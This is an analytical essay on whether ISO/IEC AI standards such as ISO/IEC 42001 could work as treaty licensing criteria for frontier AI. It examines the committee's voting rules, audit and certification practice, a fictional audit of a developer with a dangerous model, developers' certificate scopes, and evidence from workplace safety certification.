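# Could ISO/IEC AI Standards Serve as Licensing Criteria for Frontier AI?

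## What the standards are and what a licence has to decide

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish technical standards. Since 2017 they have had a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Its publications include ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk. Auditors already check companies against ISO/IEC 42001. If a treaty obliged states to license the development of the most capable AI models, its drafters might well make these standards the conditions for a licence because they already exist. Whether the standards would be suitable depends on what a standard is, how it is developed, and what a licensing authority has to decide.

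### Who writes the standards

The committee is formally called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or subcommittee 42 of the joint technical committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. The decision to create it came at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The two parent organisations considered the proposal in November 2017, and the new committee first met in April 2018. It approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, and according to ISO the chair until the end of 2027 is Wael Diab, also from the United States. The working group leaders come from other countries, including Canada, Ireland, Japan and China. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members.

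Each country has one vote. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. The last two ballots, on the "enquiry draft" and then on the final draft, are open to every national body, whatever its status in the committee. Under the procedural rules in the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), a draft is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

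The quarter rule is usually harder to meet than the two-thirds condition. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour meet the two-thirds condition, but the ten against are a third of the total, so the draft fails. It would need 23 in favour. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the ten votes against are exactly a quarter of the total and the draft passes.

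Only national bodies can vote, not governments as such. A national body can be a private association, as ANSI is, and the experts it sends to working groups act in a personal capacity. The European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International have liaison status, which lets them appoint experts but not vote. Before a draft goes to a vote, the committee has to reach consensus, which in ISO and IEC usage means no sustained opposition rather than unanimity. This procedure probably favours wording that many countries can accept, which helps a treaty drafter but may make the standard less precise.

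### "Shall", "should" and the force of law

Small words carry a lot of weight in these texts. ISO/IEC (2021), in the drafting rules that form Part 2 of the Directives, reserve "shall" for requirements. A requirement is an objectively verifiable criterion, and anyone who claims to conform to the standard has to meet it without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. ("Must" is for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. The example in the rules is that fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies.)

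An organisation can ignore every recommendation (marked by "should") in a standard and still conform to it. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 because it contains requirements, but not against ISO/IEC 23894, which is guidance. An authority could refuse a licence for ignoring a recommendation only if a law made that recommendation mandatory.

Even a standard that uses "shall" creates no obligation until something else, such as legislation or a contract, refers to it, as ISO/IEC point out in the same drafting rules. A law or treaty can give a standard legal force by naming it, which is called incorporation by reference. A static reference adopts a fixed edition, so later editions have no legal effect until lawmakers act, while a dynamic reference adopts the standard as amended from time to time. ISO and IEC make a similar distinction in their own texts, where a dated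 reference means only the edition cited and an undated one means the latest edition with its amendments.

Both kinds of reference cause problems in a treaty. With a static reference, the parties know exactly what they have signed, but the text gets older every year. A dynamic reference can keep the text current, but it gives a standards committee the power to rewrite a licensing condition. Under the voting rules, a treaty party's obligations could change through a ballot that its own national body had lost and in which countries outside the treaty had voted. A lesser problem is that ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards, so people might have to buy the rules that bind them. One dealer charges about $150 for the 18 pages of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting texts that assessors can apply.

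### Standard, certificate, accreditation, licence

Publishing a standard, certifying a company against it and granting the company state approval are separate acts by separate bodies, though they are easily confused.

A standard is a text, and a certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, often those of a standard. Commercial and other outside certification bodies issue certificates. ISO does not, so a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" is mistaken. The official vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), uses the term "object of conformity assessment" for whatever the assessor examines. The object can be a product, process, system, person or organisation, and a certificate covers only the object examined.

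An accreditation body, usually the national one, confirms that a certification body is competent to certify. The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* distinguishes this recognition of competence from certification, which confirms compliance. ISO treats accreditation as voluntary. Its *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to seek it to the certifier, and ISO says elsewhere that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A treaty that relied on certificates would have to require accreditation expressly and keep track of who oversees the accreditation bodies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) long had that role worldwide, but it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to a notice on its *What is certification?* (2021). A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over.

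A licence is a permission. *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2025), a draft safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines authorization as written permission from a regulatory or other governmental body to carry out specified activities. An earlier IAEA draft describes a licence as the legal document that grants this authorization. Some of the confusion between licences and certificates comes from terminology, because the IAEA counts "certification" among the forms that authorization can take. A certificate in nuclear regulation may therefore be a permission, whereas in ISO and IEC vocabulary it is a finding about whether something meets requirements and does not permit the holder to do anything new.

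An authority can base a licence wholly or partly on certificates, but it still has to decide whether the activity may go ahead, which the certifier did not decide. The licensing criteria are the conditions the authority must find to be met before it grants the licence.

### Why a treaty would need shared criteria

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier definition by Anderljung and colleagues, which identifies frontier AI models as those that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. Nobody knows whether a new model has such abilities before examining it, so a licensing authority would be deciding under uncertainty, and its criteria would have to specify what to examine.

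No treaty in force requires states to forbid the development of frontier models without a licence. If a treaty required only that, one state could insist on tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons while another asked only for a form and a fee, and both would comply. Developers would have a reason to move to the second state, and the other parties would have no grounds to complain, because the treaty would not define a proper licence. The parties could leave details such as the size of the fee and the name of the agency to each state, but hardly the criteria for granting or refusing a licence.

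Drafters looking for that line have good reasons to start with ISO and IEC. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and member states are used to basing their technical rules on them. ISO and IEC committees have to write their standards so that countries can adopt them unchanged as national standards. The vocabulary of conformity assessment includes a set of terms meant to help policy makers working within "regulatory and international treaty frameworks", though with trade in mind.

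The obvious alternative to ISO/IEC standards is the developers' own policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. These frameworks cover the right dangers, but they differ in their terms and procedures, and it would be awkward for a treaty to make one company's policy binding on its competitors. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks with international risk management standards. They find that the standards have a mature vocabulary and structure, tested through decades of use in high-stakes sectors, but that they often remain abstract, were not designed for frontier AI, and are not revised fast enough to keep up with the technology.

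A standard's special status in trade law depends on whether it was developed according to principles such as openness, transparency and consensus. A standard can meet all of these principles and still be useless for telling a safe model from a dangerous one, so the status does not establish that it is a suitable licensing criterion either.

### Five tests for a licensing criterion

The five tests below are this reference's own, and no treaty or standards body has issued them as a set. Most have a counterpart in the rules that ISO and IEC impose on their own drafters. Their 2026 guide to drafting texts for assessors comes closest to the first three, since it covers requirements for the object under assessment and methods, such as tests, for checking them. The example throughout is a driving licence, which combines several criteria, including an eyesight check, a theory test and a drive on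 the road. Each can be worth including even if it isn't enough to decide whether to grant the licence.

1. A criterion should concern the thing that can cause the harm. A bad driver kills people, so the examiner sits in the car and watches the candidate drive. Evidence that the driving school keeps good records would be evidence about the school. ISO/IEC lean the same way in their drafting rules: committees should usually leave out requirements on the manufacturing process and prefer tests on the final product. They allow exceptions, and one of these is the pressure vessel, where an inspector may need to see how the maker builds it. A frontier model could turn out to be more like a pressure vessel than like a driver, if tests on the finished model miss dangers that arise during training.

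2. It should separate pass from fail. At the eyesight check the candidate reads a number plate from a set distance or does not. "Sees reasonably well" would leave the examiner without a line to apply, and ISO and IEC forbid their committees phrases such as "sufficiently strong" for the same reason. It also matters who draws the line. For complex products the drafting rules let a committee ask the supplier for a list of performance data in place of exhaustive requirements, but not where health and safety are at stake. Learner drivers do not choose their own pass mark.

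3. Two competent assessors should be able to check it by a method that brings them to the same answer. This is different from having a line. A maximum reaction time of so many milliseconds would separate pass from fail perfectly well on paper, yet if two examiners with stopwatches got different figures for the same learner, the result would depend on who turned up that morning. ISO and IEC admit only requirements that someone can objectively verify, and they exclude claims about a product's reliability or lifetime when no known test could confirm them in a reasonably short time.

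4. It should track the severe harms that the licence exists to prevent. Neat parallel parking is easy to mark and examiners would rarely disagree about it, but few people die of bad parking. A driving test that measured little else would do well on the second and third tests and still put dangerous drivers on the road. The nearest source in the drafting rules is a general one, that the choice of what to standardise depends on the aim of the document, with health and safety among the possible aims. For a frontier licence the aim follows from the definition of frontier AI, which turns on severe risk to public safety. Fairness in hiring software or the accuracy of a chatbot may deserve regulation, but under some other law.

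5. It should stay current. Theory questions from before the age of motorways would still have right and wrong answers, and new drivers who had passed would join fast traffic with no idea how to do it. Under the 2026 procedural rules of ISO/IEC, every standard has a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect it to remain unchanged. The limit is five years for a first edition and up to 12 more after each decision to confirm the text, although a committee may start a revision at any time.

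## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and what its certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, first published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. Its requirements cover how an organisation sets policy, assigns roles, assesses risk and reviews its work, but do not specify any property that a product must have. In the driving-licence example, it would be a standard for the driving school. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply it, so the same requirements have to suit both a frontier developer and a dentist whose website has a booking chatbot. That breadth probably explains much of the vagueness in the text.

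### Clauses 4 to 10

Clauses 1 to 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 give the scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles in its standards for quality management and information security, so a company already certified to one of those will have much of the paperwork in place. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the common design as a plan-do-check-act cycle. Roughly, the organisation plans how to deal with its AI risks (Clauses 4 to 7), carries out the plan (Clause 8), checks the results (Clause 9), corrects what went wrong (Clause 10) and starts again.

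Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine which internal and external issues affect its AI work, what its systems are for, and whether it is a provider, a producer, a customer or something else. It must also list the people and bodies with a stake, decide which of their requirements it will address, and then define and document the scope of the management system. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, which reproduces the 2023 text as a draft European standard, also requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but Clause 4 has no similar requirement about weapons.

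Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. They must also name who is responsible for conformity and who reports to them on how the management system performs.

Clause 6, discussed in more detail below, covers risk. Clause 7 covers resources and requires the organisation to ensure that its people are competent and to keep evidence of their competence. Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out the assessments planned under Clause 6 and document the results.

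Clause 9 requires monitoring, an internal audit programme and periodic management reviews, but Davies points out in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that the organisation decides what to monitor and measure. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct every nonconformity, meaning any failure to fulfil a requirement, and to remove the cause so that the failure does not recur.

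### Assessing risks and impacts

The risk process in Clause 6 has five steps.

1. The organisation sets its risk criteria, the terms of reference for judging whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. (In ISO usage a risk is an "effect of uncertainty" and can be good as well as bad.)
3. It analyses each risk by assessing the consequences for the organisation, for individuals and for societies, and, where applicable, a realistic likelihood. From these it determines a level of risk.
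4. It evaluates the risks, which in ISO texts means comparing them with the criteria and ranking them for treatment. This is different from a model evaluation, a test of what a model can or tends to do.
5. It treats the risks by choosing measures, called controls, and drawing up a plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The organisation itself writes the criteria in step 1 and sets the objectives that step 2 starts from. A developer whose AI objectives were about revenue and uptime could complete all five steps while spending most of its effort on risks to those objectives. Step 3 partly limits this by requiring the analysis to include harm to society from every listed risk, but it applies only to risks already on the list.

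A separate duty, the AI system impact assessment, makes that more likely. The organisation must have a formal process for assessing what its systems could do to individuals, groups and societies, whatever its own objectives are. Davies says the assessment must include "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and *6.1.4*, from the compliance-software vendor Cyberday, paraphrases the clause in much the same way. For a frontier developer in 2026, help with biological weapons is surely foreseeable, since the leading developers' own safety frameworks discuss it. Cyberday's *8.4* adds that the organisation repeats the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it makes or proposes a significant change, and keeps the results.

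ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to do such an assessment. According to the official abstract (IEC, 2025), it gives guidance on when in a system's life cycle to carry one out, how to document it and how to fit it into an organisation's wider risk management. The final draft from ISO/IEC has chapters on reasonably foreseeable impacts and on measures against harms, a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001. A comparison table on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, lists further steps from an earlier draft, including allocating responsibilities, approving the assessment and reviewing it later.

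A developer that followed all this would produce a much better assessment than the clause alone requires. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an auditor cannot record a nonconformity just because a developer did not use it.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings. *Crosswalk* (2024), from AI Verify Foundation, the Singapore body behind the AI Verify testing framework, lists them all by title.

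| Heading | Controls | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | The AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documentation of resources, including data, tools, computing and people |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | The process, its records, effects on individuals and groups, effects on society |
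| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Objectives and processes for responsible development, specification, design records, verification and validation, deployment, monitoring, technical documentation, event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Data for development, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, incidents, information for interested parties |
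| A.9 Use | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, intended use |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers |

The control closest to a model evaluation is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. Cyberday's *A.6.2.4* paraphrases it as requiring the organisation to document its procedures for checking its systems and specify how and when to use them. The organisation chooses which tests to use. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides, describes the life-cycle controls in general as setting requirements for the process but leaving "many details undefined".

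Annex B explains how to implement each control in Annex A and runs to about 25 pages, compared with Annex A's four. ISO and IEC label Annex B "normative", meaning that it counts towards conformity, but most of its sentences use "should". Under the clause on risk treatment, organisations must consider the guidance in Annex B but do not have to follow it.

An organisation also does not have to apply all 38 controls. It first decides which controls it needs to address its own risks, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary. It lists the controls it applies in a Statement of Applicability, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. According to the text in iTeh Standards, an organisation can justify excluding a control because its risk assessment does not find the control necessary or because no applicable external requirement demands it. It can exclude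 a control for all its systems or only for particular ones. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as one that "does not mandate specific AI controls" but supplies a checklist.

Many exclusions are harmless. For example, a firm that only buys finished chatbots has little use for a control on preparing training data. But a frontier developer could also exclude A.8.3, on external reporting, by arguing that its risk assessment shows no need for it and that no law requires it. The auditor can reject this argument if it contradicts the risk assessment, but rejecting it is harder if it follows from a weak assessment. The Statement cannot exclude the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10, so a developer must still assess impacts on society even if it excludes the control on that subject.

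A developer can also add its own controls. If it listed "no release until outside biologists have tested the model", the auditor would have something concrete to check. ISO and IEC caution in a note to the definition of "control" that controls may not always have the effect their users intend or assume.

### From scope to certificate

A company seeking certification first chooses the scope. Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that organisations can set the scope "as they see fit". Manimbo, who leads the AI and ISO services of Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, presents this as an advantage because a company can match the scope to the laws it has to obey. The standard's definitions also allow a narrow scope. If the scope covers only part of a company, "organization" refers to that part and "top management" to the people who run it. A company could therefore certify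 its cloud business and leave out its research laboratory.

The client then signs a contract with a certification body. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* commits the firm to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Under those rules, the initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the client's documents, check that the scope makes sense and decide whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch work and examine records to find out whether people do what the documents prescribe. They check samples because there is too much evidence to review in full.

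Auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity and grade it as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certifier can issue a certificate only after the client has corrected it and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, the client needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify.

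The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the first audit, and a recertification audit must take place before the certificate expires. Schellman suspends clients that break the conditions of certification and lists the suspension in a public directory. It does not publish complaints against its clients unless a court requires it to, so an authority that relied on certificates would need its own right to see the complaints.

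The general rules were not written with AI in mind, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements them for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists the new standard's main subjects as auditor competence, the calculation of audit time and the contents of certification documents. Audit time matters because clients pay for auditors by the day and certifiers compete for clients. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* claims that ISO/IEC 42006 ensures that certificates from different accredited bodies mean the same thing. It should help, but even equally competent auditors will still check each client against criteria and tests that the client chose. Google's and Anthropic's first certificates, from December 2024 and January 2025, predate ISO/IEC 42006.

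### An audit of a dangerous model

Suppose Northgate, a fictional developer, has trained a model that can give someone with ordinary laboratory skills real help in making a biological weapon. Northgate does not know this when it applies for certification. It includes model training in the scope, although it doesn't have to.

For stage 1, the auditor asks for the scope statement, the AI policy, the risk criteria, the risk and impact assessments, the treatment plan, the Statement of Applicability, and reports of an internal audit and a management review. The documents are in good order. The impact assessment lists help with biological weapons as a foreseeable misuse. Northgate's criteria divide risks into low, medium and high, and let it accept a medium risk if the model's answers are filtered. Its staff asked the model 200 multiple-choice biology questions, spent an afternoon trying to get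 dangerous answers from it, and rated the risk as medium. The head of product approved the treatment plan and accepted the remaining risk.

In stage 2 the auditor interviews the people who ran the test and asks for their training records. The auditor compares the test record with Northgate's written procedure, checks that the filter is running, and picks a few entries from the release log to see whether Northgate repeated the impact assessment after significant changes. The auditor also asks how an employee who thought the test was too easy could have reported that concern.

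SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a vendor's guide, says companies commonly assess impacts only once, at the design stage, and consider only effects on the individual user. If Northgate had done that, the auditor could record a nonconformity, and a major one if the whole process had lapsed. The auditor could also record a nonconformity if a procedure required a test before release but no record of the test existed, if no designated manager had accepted a remaining risk, or if the Statement of Applicability omitted an Annex A control without giving a reason. Northgate could correct most of these failings without changing the model.

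Northgate has none of these problems, because it has a process and can prove that it followed it. The auditor finds no nonconformity and Northgate gets its certificate, even though multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows about biology and reveal little about whether it can guide a person through practical work.

A strict auditor would have one good argument against this, based on the standard's requirement for a risk assessment process designed so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". A test that misses the danger it is meant to detect is not valid in any ordinary sense, and an auditor with a background in biosecurity might well record a nonconformity on that ground. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no reference test to compare Northgate's with, so the finding would be one expert's opinion against another's. Northgate could appeal (Schellman,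 for example, passes appeals to staff outside the audit team), and a different auditor might have accepted the test. The requirement for valid results therefore allows an auditor to object but does not oblige one to.

A more troubling case is that Northgate runs a better test, discovers the danger and releases the model anyway. Its criteria might permit a high risk when senior management considers the benefits large enough. The standard requires criteria that help distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it does not classify any particular risk as unacceptable. With the assessment, the plan and the signature on file, Northgate has done what Clause 6 requires. A certifier might still refuse, out of conscience or fear for its reputation, but it would have trouble naming a requirement that Northgate had not met. If the law prohibited such a release, the auditor would have stronger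 grounds to refuse because the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, though the limit would then come from the law rather than the standard.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require the auditor to query the model. The standard defines an audit as a process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which here are requirements on the management system. Manimbo writes that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". An auditor may still watch a test or ask for another one.

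A company can be certified before it trains a dangerous model. If Northgate had earned its certificate in January with an older, harmless model and trained the dangerous one in March, the certificate would have stayed valid. Northgate would have had to repeat its impact assessment for the new model, but the auditors might not see that assessment until the next surveillance audit, up to a year after certification, and then only if it was in their sample.

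### What the frontier developers have certified

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all state publicly that they have a certified or independently audited AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. None of them lists the training of frontier models as part of the scope in these statements.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The announcement mentions processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, and "rigorous testing", which suggests that the certificate covers model development. But it does not quote the scope, and refers readers to the certificate in the company's Trust Center. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials, but the page is about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers users of the consumer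 products elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry registry, does not give the scope either. These sources do not establish whether the certificate covers training or only the commercial services.

OpenAI makes the broadest statement. As of October 2026, its *Security & privacy* page describes a management system that covers its AI models as well as its consumer and business products. The page lists OpenAI's role as "AI producer and AI provider" and displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge. The standard's category of "AI producers" includes AI developers, so the wording suggests that the system covers development and may well include training. But it could also refer only to models that OpenAI has released in products, which would exclude models still in training or in internal use. OpenAI's more detailed *Product compliance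 status* (2026) does not resolve this. It shows which audits apply to each product, but its columns for enterprise products cover security and privacy standards and omit ISO/IEC 42001.

Google and Microsoft list specific products as certified. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and announced the cloud certificate in December 2024 (Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). The list does not include Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains the Gemini models. Microsoft reports certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that offers models from Microsoft and other developers. On a separate compliance page, Microsoft says that outside auditors regularly check Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. For most of these services, the certified organisation starts with a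 model that another developer, or another part of the company, has already trained.

A certificate's scope can be more specific than that. IBM has an accredited certificate for the management system of its Granite models, a family of open-source language models that few people would count as frontier AI. A licensing authority could in principle require a scope that named a frontier model and its training runs. If it required only "an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate", an applicant could qualify with one for an office assistant, because applicants choose the scope.

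Companies also tend to overstate what their certificates show. Google (2024) told its Workspace customers that the standard "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". The auditors examined a management system by sampling, and Northgate could have made the same claim about its model. Certifiers choose their words more carefully. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality management under ISO 9001 disclaims any assurance about the organisation's performance, because of the limits of sample-based assessment. ISO 9001 is a different standard, but the audit followed ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules that also apply to ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

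## Does a process requirement make a good licensing criterion?

In its claim about Gemini, Google treats evidence about a company's management as evidence about its product. People drew that inference long before AI. Governments have regulated meat plants, chemical works and shipping companies by requiring them to manage their risks, and private bodies have certified factories' management systems for decades. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a record, so those older fields offer the best evidence on whether a licensing authority could safely draw the same inference.

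### Technique, result or management

A state that wants fewer accidents at chemical plants can prescribe a technique, such as a particular kind of valve. It can prescribe a result, such as a limit on how much gas may escape, and let each plant work out how to meet it. Or it can require each plant to study what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and train staff to follow them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based rules, and sort them by the stage at which the state steps in. A management rule applies when a firm plans, a technology rule when it acts, and a performance rule when its work affects other people.

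For frontier AI, a technology rule might require developers to remove papers on dangerous pathogens from their training data. A performance rule might forbid the release of any model that helps novices complete a specified laboratory task much more often than an internet search does. A treaty that made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory would create a management rule.

American meat and poultry plants have worked under a process requirement since the 1990s. Government inspectors used to rely on sight and smell to check carcasses, which is a poor way to detect bacteria, so in 1996 the Department of Agriculture required plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant draws a flow chart of its production, lists the hazards at every stage and identifies the points where it can control them. It sets a limit for each point, checks that the process stays within it, and finds and removes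 the cause of any breach. The rules give examples of hazards but leave the limits to the plant, much as ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the risk criteria to the developer.

Under the meat rule, however, inspectors may also take samples and make their own measurements, and a plant that ships contaminated food breaks the rule no matter how good its plan was. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to carry out its plans, which some management rules do not. (A Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe, for example, makes firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them follow the plan.) But the standard has no equivalent of the ban on shipping contaminated food.

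### The objection, premise by premise

The argument against using a management-system certificate to decide who gets a licence is short:

1. Whether a developer gets a licence should depend on how dangerous its model is.
2. A developer can have a sound management system and still produce a dangerous model.
3. So a certificate for the management system cannot settle whether to grant the licence.

(The EU's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 under its product law has a similar basis.)

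Premise 1 is true of a licence as a whole but not of every condition in it, as the eyesight check for drivers shows. A condition can also indicate danger indirectly. If certified developers produced dangerous models far less often than other developers, a certificate would be evidence about a model even if no auditor had examined it.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if it means only that a certified developer can release a dangerous model. Northgate was a fictional example. In LRQA's *The Future in Focus*, a speaker for a company that sells certification concedes the general point that a certificate for safety management does not require any particular level of safety. But how much weight an authority can put on a certificate depends on how often certified developers release dangerous models. It could put a lot of weight on the certificate if one in a thousand did, and almost none if half did.

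The conclusion is only that the certificate cannot settle the matter, so it does not depend on that frequency. The argument for it seems sound. The two premises do not support the stronger claim, which critics of process standards sometimes make, that a certificate should play no part in licensing. That claim would need evidence about how much safer certified organisations are.

The argument also takes for granted that the authority has something better to go on.

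### When regulators cannot measure the danger

The case for management rules is strongest when the government does not know what would prevent harm. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms usually know more than the government about how their work causes harm and what would prevent it, and then ask how much it costs the government to catch up.

If officials can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, they can set a performance standard and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If most firms have similar operations and their technology is stable, officials can study the problem once and prescribe a technique. When measurement is expensive and firms differ from one another or keep changing, neither approach works well, and Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical justification for regulating management instead. The regulator requires firms to look for hazards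 and deal with them, and relies on the firms' own knowledge to fill in the details.

Process requirements may also have side benefits. Employees may find their own company's rules more reasonable than the government's and follow them better, and outside certifiers can relieve overstretched inspectors. A duty to analyse risks also makes firms examine dangers they would otherwise not find worth studying. This last benefit could be substantial for frontier AI, because a developer would have to consider whether its model could help with a biological weapon, even if it had never done so before.

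Frontier AI seems to meet the conditions. The developer knows how it trained the model and has tested it for months, while the authority sees it late and from outside. Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is. A technique written into law this year could be obsolete next year, a point that companies in the industry emphasize. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told the think tank CEPA that rigid, prescriptive laws struggle to keep up with the technology, and that standards gave Synthesia a structure for managing its risks.

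The fit is weaker than it looks, however, because the cost of measurement depends on the number of firms. A government with thousands of meat plants to supervise cannot put a laboratory in each. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a state that licensed them could spend millions on examining each applicant. Frontier developers are also fairly similar at any given moment, since they train similar models on similar chips. A technology rule would fail here mostly because the technology changes quickly, which is a reason to update the rule often as well as to regulate management.

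Incentives are a bigger problem. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms may have superior knowledge but lack the motivation to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. A food company that poisons its customers loses them, so it has its own reason to keep its food safe. A frontier developer has a similar reason to keep its chatbot from insulting people, but a weaker one to prevent a small chance of mass death, because strangers would bear most of the loss. The developer's own planning is therefore least trustworthy on the risks that matter most to a licensing authority.

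Coglianese and Lazer also warn that what counts as good management is ambiguous, and that regulators have to make sure firms really build public goals into their plans. Otherwise, they think firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public. Coglianese and Nash are similarly cautious in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They think such strategies deserve more attention because they can produce good results, but doubt the results are large or reliable enough to make these strategies the main means of environmental protection.

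### Do certified workplaces have fewer accidents?

Workplace safety is a good place to look for evidence because its management-system standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in design and injuries are counted. The standard was OHSAS 18001, published in 1999, until ISO 45001 replaced it. Both require an organisation to assess hazards, assign responsibilities and correct failures, but neither sets a maximum number of injuries.

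A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces can mislead, because companies choose whether to seek certification. If careful companies are more likely to apply, certified workplaces will have fewer injuries even if certification does nothing. Selection effects can also make certification look less effective than it is, when companies in dangerous trades seek certificates to reassure their customers.

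Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate the effect of certification from selection. They combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual American workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. There was a selection effect, since the certified workplaces had been safer to begin with. But certification also seemed to reduce injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by an estimated 24%.

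This is the best evidence in favour of certification, but it has limits. According to BSI's *Prioritizing people*, the certified group was only about 300 establishments. The injury figures came from the government, but the certifiers supplied the certification data, as Bureau Veritas, itself a certifier, acknowledges. Matching also removes only the differences that appear in the data. If a new manager who cared about safety both fixed a factory's machines and applied for a certificate, the method could wrongly attribute the safety improvement to certification.

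Studies in other countries are less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees (54.3 against 62.4) and fewer serious ones (0.80 against 1.27), but neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in fatal accidents was significant, and certified firms had more of them (0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05). This doesn't show that certification causes deaths, because deaths at work are so rare that a few can move an average a long way, and certification was more common in dangerous sectors. That selection effect ran in the opposite direction from the American one.

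*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) compared matched pairs of workplaces in South Korea. The certified ones had a more safety-friendly internal environment but no significant difference in injuries or deaths. Joo and Baek suggest this is because the standard was still new in Korea and does not require good safety results.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms in Ontario for four years after they joined a programme run by the province's workplace insurance board, again with a matched comparison group. It reports limited evidence of an overall effect. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries that led to time off work fell by 19% relative to the comparison group in manufacturing and by 8% in larger firms, but not noticeably in construction, healthcare or smaller firms. The fall was 9% in firms that had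 progressed through the programme, which hints that doing the work matters more than signing up.

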